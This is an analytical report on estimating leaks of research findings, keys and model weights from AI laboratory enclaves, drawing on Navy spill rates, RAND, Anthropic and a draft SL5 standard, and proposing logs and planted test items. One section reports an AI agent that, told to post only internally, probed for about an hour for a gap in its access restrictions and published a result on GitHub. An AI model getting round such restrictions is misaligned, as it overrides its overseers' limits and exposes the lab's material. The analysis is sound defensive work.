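E-mailing a 1-terabyte weight file in 25-megabyte attachments would take 40,000 messages, so nobody will leak one by choosing the wrong address. The Navy's misdirected e-mails and typed paragraphs therefore provide useful evidence about leaks of plots, logs and findings, but hardly any about leaks of weights.

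Weights are also easier to guard because they are large. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an online forum post, suggested capping the total data that the servers running a model can send out, so that even an intruder with full control of those servers could not remove the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can have taken at most 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. Text also compresses better than weights, so a laboratory could compress its models' answers and set a lower cap.

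If a laboratory's staff send out 50,000 files a year, averaging 1 megabyte each, they send 50 gigabytes a year and would take 20 years to send a terabyte. But a cap on volume would not stop small items from leaking, because a one-page finding or a 32-byte key fits within any limit that lets people work.

A model that serves the public has to send out far more text than this. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes putting a less capable model in front of the most capable one. The less capable model would write the full answers, using only a few bits of help from the most capable model.

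Weights could still get out by accident in ways that spill records barely cover. Someone might set a storage folder to public, as happened with the Army's cloud bucket in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list configuration errors and poorly protected extra copies among their routes for leaks. They also cite RAND's earlier finding that more than 11 per cent of reported US data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself. That figure is a share of breaches, so it doesn't measure how often an organisation has one. Extra copies are plausible, because researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

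If a log containing a storage key reaches a public website, anyone who finds the key may be able to download the weights directly, unless the storage blocks outside connections. Estimating the leakage of small items such as keys is therefore also the first step in estimating the leakage of weights.

### What laboratories and institutes have published

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five levels of protection in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). At the time, SecurityWeek reported that the necessary measures, including completely isolated networks, might take five years to put in place.

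By the following spring, Anthropic was limiting the data that could leave the systems holding its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as "preliminary". The company expected to tighten them until an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being caught, and thought it might eventually have to move weights to a network with no outside connection. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

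Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to work out how data was leaving its systems. This is encouraging, because a laboratory must know those routes before it can count crossings. The company also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It did not say how many there were, but evidently some work could not proceed under the standard rules, as was the case on the 12 per cent of SIPRNet machines that kept their disc drives.

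The most detailed plan for an enclave is a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for a non-profit task force. It sets out requirements for a laboratory that wants protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The draft describes two boundaries. Researchers would work on a network with no outside connection, though it could extend to several offices. Within that network, the weights would be kept in smaller enclaves, each confined to one building, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Many plots and logs would therefore cross only the inner boundary, because the colleagues who need them would already be on the wider network. A laboratory should count the two kinds of crossing separately, because a finding that moves from an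 enclave to the wider sealed network may not be a spill, while one that reaches the internet could be impossible to recover.

Transfers between enclaves that exceed the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, although they mention a daily exchange of drives as a speculative possibility. With a daily exchange, people would routinely carry very large files out of the building, so a lost drive could become a bigger risk for weights than any e-mail.

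For research findings, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of their own, and expect staff to notice the constraints from the third level up. At the fifth, staff could work on the most sensitive findings only at approved sites, and the rules would allow no exceptions, even when systems were down. Someone with a deadline during an outage would have to wait or bypass the rules. The 20 experts RAND consulted largely agreed that strict measures are costly, but not on whether the protection is worth it.

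### A research result that reached a public website

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now also move material across boundaries.

OpenAI was testing an internal model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for adjusting the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, then posted the result on GitHub.

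OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it and cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. The episode shows how little a laboratory can recover once a compact finding becomes public, because deleting a file from 30 inboxes doesn't make competitors forget the method.

The model's transfer of the result was clearly an off-channel crossing. It may also have been a spill, but OpenAI did not say how sensitive it considered the result. The case is not good evidence that friction in approved transfers causes such crossings, because the approved route to Slack was open. The crossing came from conflicting instructions and a model that kept trying after the system blocked it. The case also can't be used to estimate a rate, because OpenAI gives no total for the transfers its models made.

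### Scaling up from the Navy

For a laboratory where 500 people work both inside and outside the enclave, the simplest estimate assumes one ordinary computer per person and the same rate of spills as on the Navy's intranet in 2008, which was 0.11 to 1.2 per 1,000 computers. The laboratory would then record 0.05 to 0.6 spills a year, or at most one every 20 months.

This estimate is probably too low, because the Navy's rate is an average over its whole intranet, and many of its users must have handled Secret information rarely or never. All 500 people at the laboratory handle sensitive material every week. If we assume that only a tenth of the Navy's users did so, and that they caused all the spills, the comparable rate would be ten times as high, giving 0.5 to 6 recorded spills at the laboratory.

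If the Navy recorded only a fifth of its spills, another assumption, the laboratory's real total would be roughly 3 to 30 a year.

The estimate could be lower for an enclave built now, which could scan every outgoing file and make copying much harder than it was on a military network in 2008. But the Navy had guides to what was secret and decades of practice in marking it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that researchers may not recognise which technical details are protected and which they could publish. Without a written guide, two people at the laboratory could disagree about whether the same plot was a spill.

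The estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Hillary Clinton's mailbox contained about 13 classified chains a year, so 500 people with mail like hers would have 6,500 a year. Few researchers would have correspondence like a Secretary of State's, but the Navy's average computer user is not obviously a better match.

### Counting crossings instead

A better method starts from the number of times material leaves the enclave. If each of the 500 people takes something out twice a week for 50 weeks, there are 50,000 crossings a year. If one crossing in 10,000 includes material that should have stayed inside, there are five spills a year. If one in 1,000 does, there are 50.

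All three inputs are assumptions. No published source gives an error rate for files leaving an AI laboratory, and the military has not published one for its own transfers.

The closest figure comes from software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat a statistic from RAND's 2024 report that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes to code) on GitHub contain an unprotected secret, such as a password or key. At that rate, 50,000 crossings would produce 275 spills. But the rate may be too high for keys, because people can commit code without review, a plot is much less likely than code to contain a password, and automatic scanners should catch many keys by their recognisable format. The rate is no guide for findings, because a sentence that reveals a training method has no such format.

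| Basis | What is assumed | Spills a year |
|---|---|---|
| Navy rates, unadjusted | One computer each; staff resemble average Navy users | 0.05 to 0.6 recorded |
| Navy rates, adjusted | A tenth of Navy users caused all the spills; the Navy recorded a fifth of them | 3 to 30 |
| Crossings, low error rate | 50,000 crossings; 1 in 10,000 goes wrong | 5 |
| Crossings, high error rate | 50,000 crossings; 1 in 1,000 goes wrong | 50 |
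| GitHub commits | 50,000 crossings; each is as risky as an unreviewed commit | 275 |

The adjusted Navy range overlaps with the two crossing estimates, but that is no reason to trust any of them more, because different guesses about Navy users would have moved the range by a factor of ten.

A single error rate also leaves out the effect of transfer friction. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 crossings bypass the approved route, and each is 40 times as likely to cause a spill, as in the invented organisation described earlier. If approved crossings have an error rate of one in 10,000, the 49,000 approved ones cause about five spills and the other 1,000 cause four, so two per cent of the traffic would account for nearly half the spills. The rate would also vary over the year, because hurried reviewers miss more, and it could be far above average in the week before a model's release.

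None of these estimates covers findings that researchers reveal in conversation. RAND's experts gave no counts, but they considered this a major risk because researchers talk about their work at conferences and parties. If the experts are right, a laboratory could check every file perfectly and still leak many of its findings.

The estimate for small items can be extended to weights, because a spilled item may be a key to them. If there are five spills a year, one in ten contains a key to the weights, and one such key in 20 works from outside, a spill would expose the weights about once in 40 years (5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.025 a year). These fractions are invented. A laboratory can reduce the share of keys that work from outside without slowing anyone's work, for example by making keys expire within hours or refusing outside connections.

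### What a year without known spills would prove

The laboratory might instead find no spills in a whole year. This would be good news, but it would not mean that none had occurred.

This estimate again assumes that the laboratory would record only a fifth of its spills. If it had five spills a year, it would record one on average, and by chance it would record none in more than a third of years. If it had 50 a year, it would record ten on average, and a year with no recorded spills would be extremely unlikely.

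The usual way to express this is an upper bound. If spills occur independently and the expected number of recorded ones is *m*, the chance of recording none is e^(−m), which falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 3. The highest spill rate reasonably consistent with a clean year is therefore:

**Upper bound per crossing = 3 ÷ (recorded share × crossings) = 3 ÷ (0.2 × 50,000) = 0.0003**

That is three spills per 10,000 crossings, or 15 a year. If the true rate were higher, a year with no spills would happen less than 5% of the time.

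The yearly bound of 15 is 3 divided by the recorded share of 0.2, so it does not depend on the number of crossings. A laboratory could calculate its own bound without knowing how many files leave its enclave, provided it knew its recorded share. If that share were 5 per cent, the bound would rise to 60 a year, and a clean year would no longer rule out the high estimate of 50. If the share were 50 per cent, the bound would be six. Two clean years in a row with the same share would halve the bound.

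The recorded share is therefore the most important number to measure, and the fifth used here has no evidence behind it.

### What the laboratory should log

A laboratory building an enclave can replace these assumptions with measurements much more easily than the Pentagon can, because it can design the route out from the start. It would need much the same records as the before-and-after test of a transfer rule, plus results from planted test items:

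| Record | What it would replace or show |
|---|---|
| Every approved crossing, with its type, size and destination | The assumed 50,000 crossings |
| Waiting time for each request, by hour and day | How much friction staff face, especially on busy days |
| Requests refused, delayed or withdrawn, with the reason | How much sensitive material people try to send in good faith, and how often they give up |
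| Spills by route, with who found each one | The share caused by approved crossings, unapproved ones and typing or talking |
| Results for planted test items | The assumed error rate and recorded share |

Estimating leakage requires two kinds of planted item. The first goes into the queue of files waiting to leave the enclave, to measure how often reviewers and scanners miss something. It could be an invented research finding inside an ordinary plot, or a fake key in a log. Someone has to remove each item that gets through before it goes further.

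If the laboratory planted 300 items a year, about six a week, and reviewers missed 15, the miss rate would be 5 per cent, with a plausible range of about 3 to 8. The miss rate and the log of refusals together give an estimate of real spills. If reviewers also stopped 95 genuine secrets that year, a 95 per cent catch rate would imply that they saw about 100 and let about five through. The true number would be higher if genuine secrets are harder to recognise than planted ones, which seems likely, since whoever invents the test items knows what the secret is.

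The second kind of item goes on the laboratory's ordinary internal network, where staff might come across it as they would a real spill. If they reported 20 of 100 such items, the recorded share would be about 20 per cent, with a plausible range of 13 to 29. The upper bound after a year with no recorded spills would then be between 10 and 23 spills instead of exactly 15.

Some laboratories may already have suitable tools. Anthropic uses honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "canary traps", false information planted to help trace a leak. Both are meant to catch thieves, but a similar decoy could test whether honest employees notice and report a mistake. Staff should know in general that such tests happen, and nobody should be punished for failing one.

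Withdrawn transfer requests would be the most direct evidence on transfer friction. The laboratory would still have the requested file, so it could search its ordinary network for the same content. If a researcher withdrew a request to transfer a plot after waiting three hours, and a screenshot of the plot appeared in the company chat that afternoon, the laboratory would have found a transfer that bypassed the approved channel. It would also know how long the researcher had waited. The search would work just as well for plots that contained nothing secret, so the laboratory could find these transfers without waiting for a spill.
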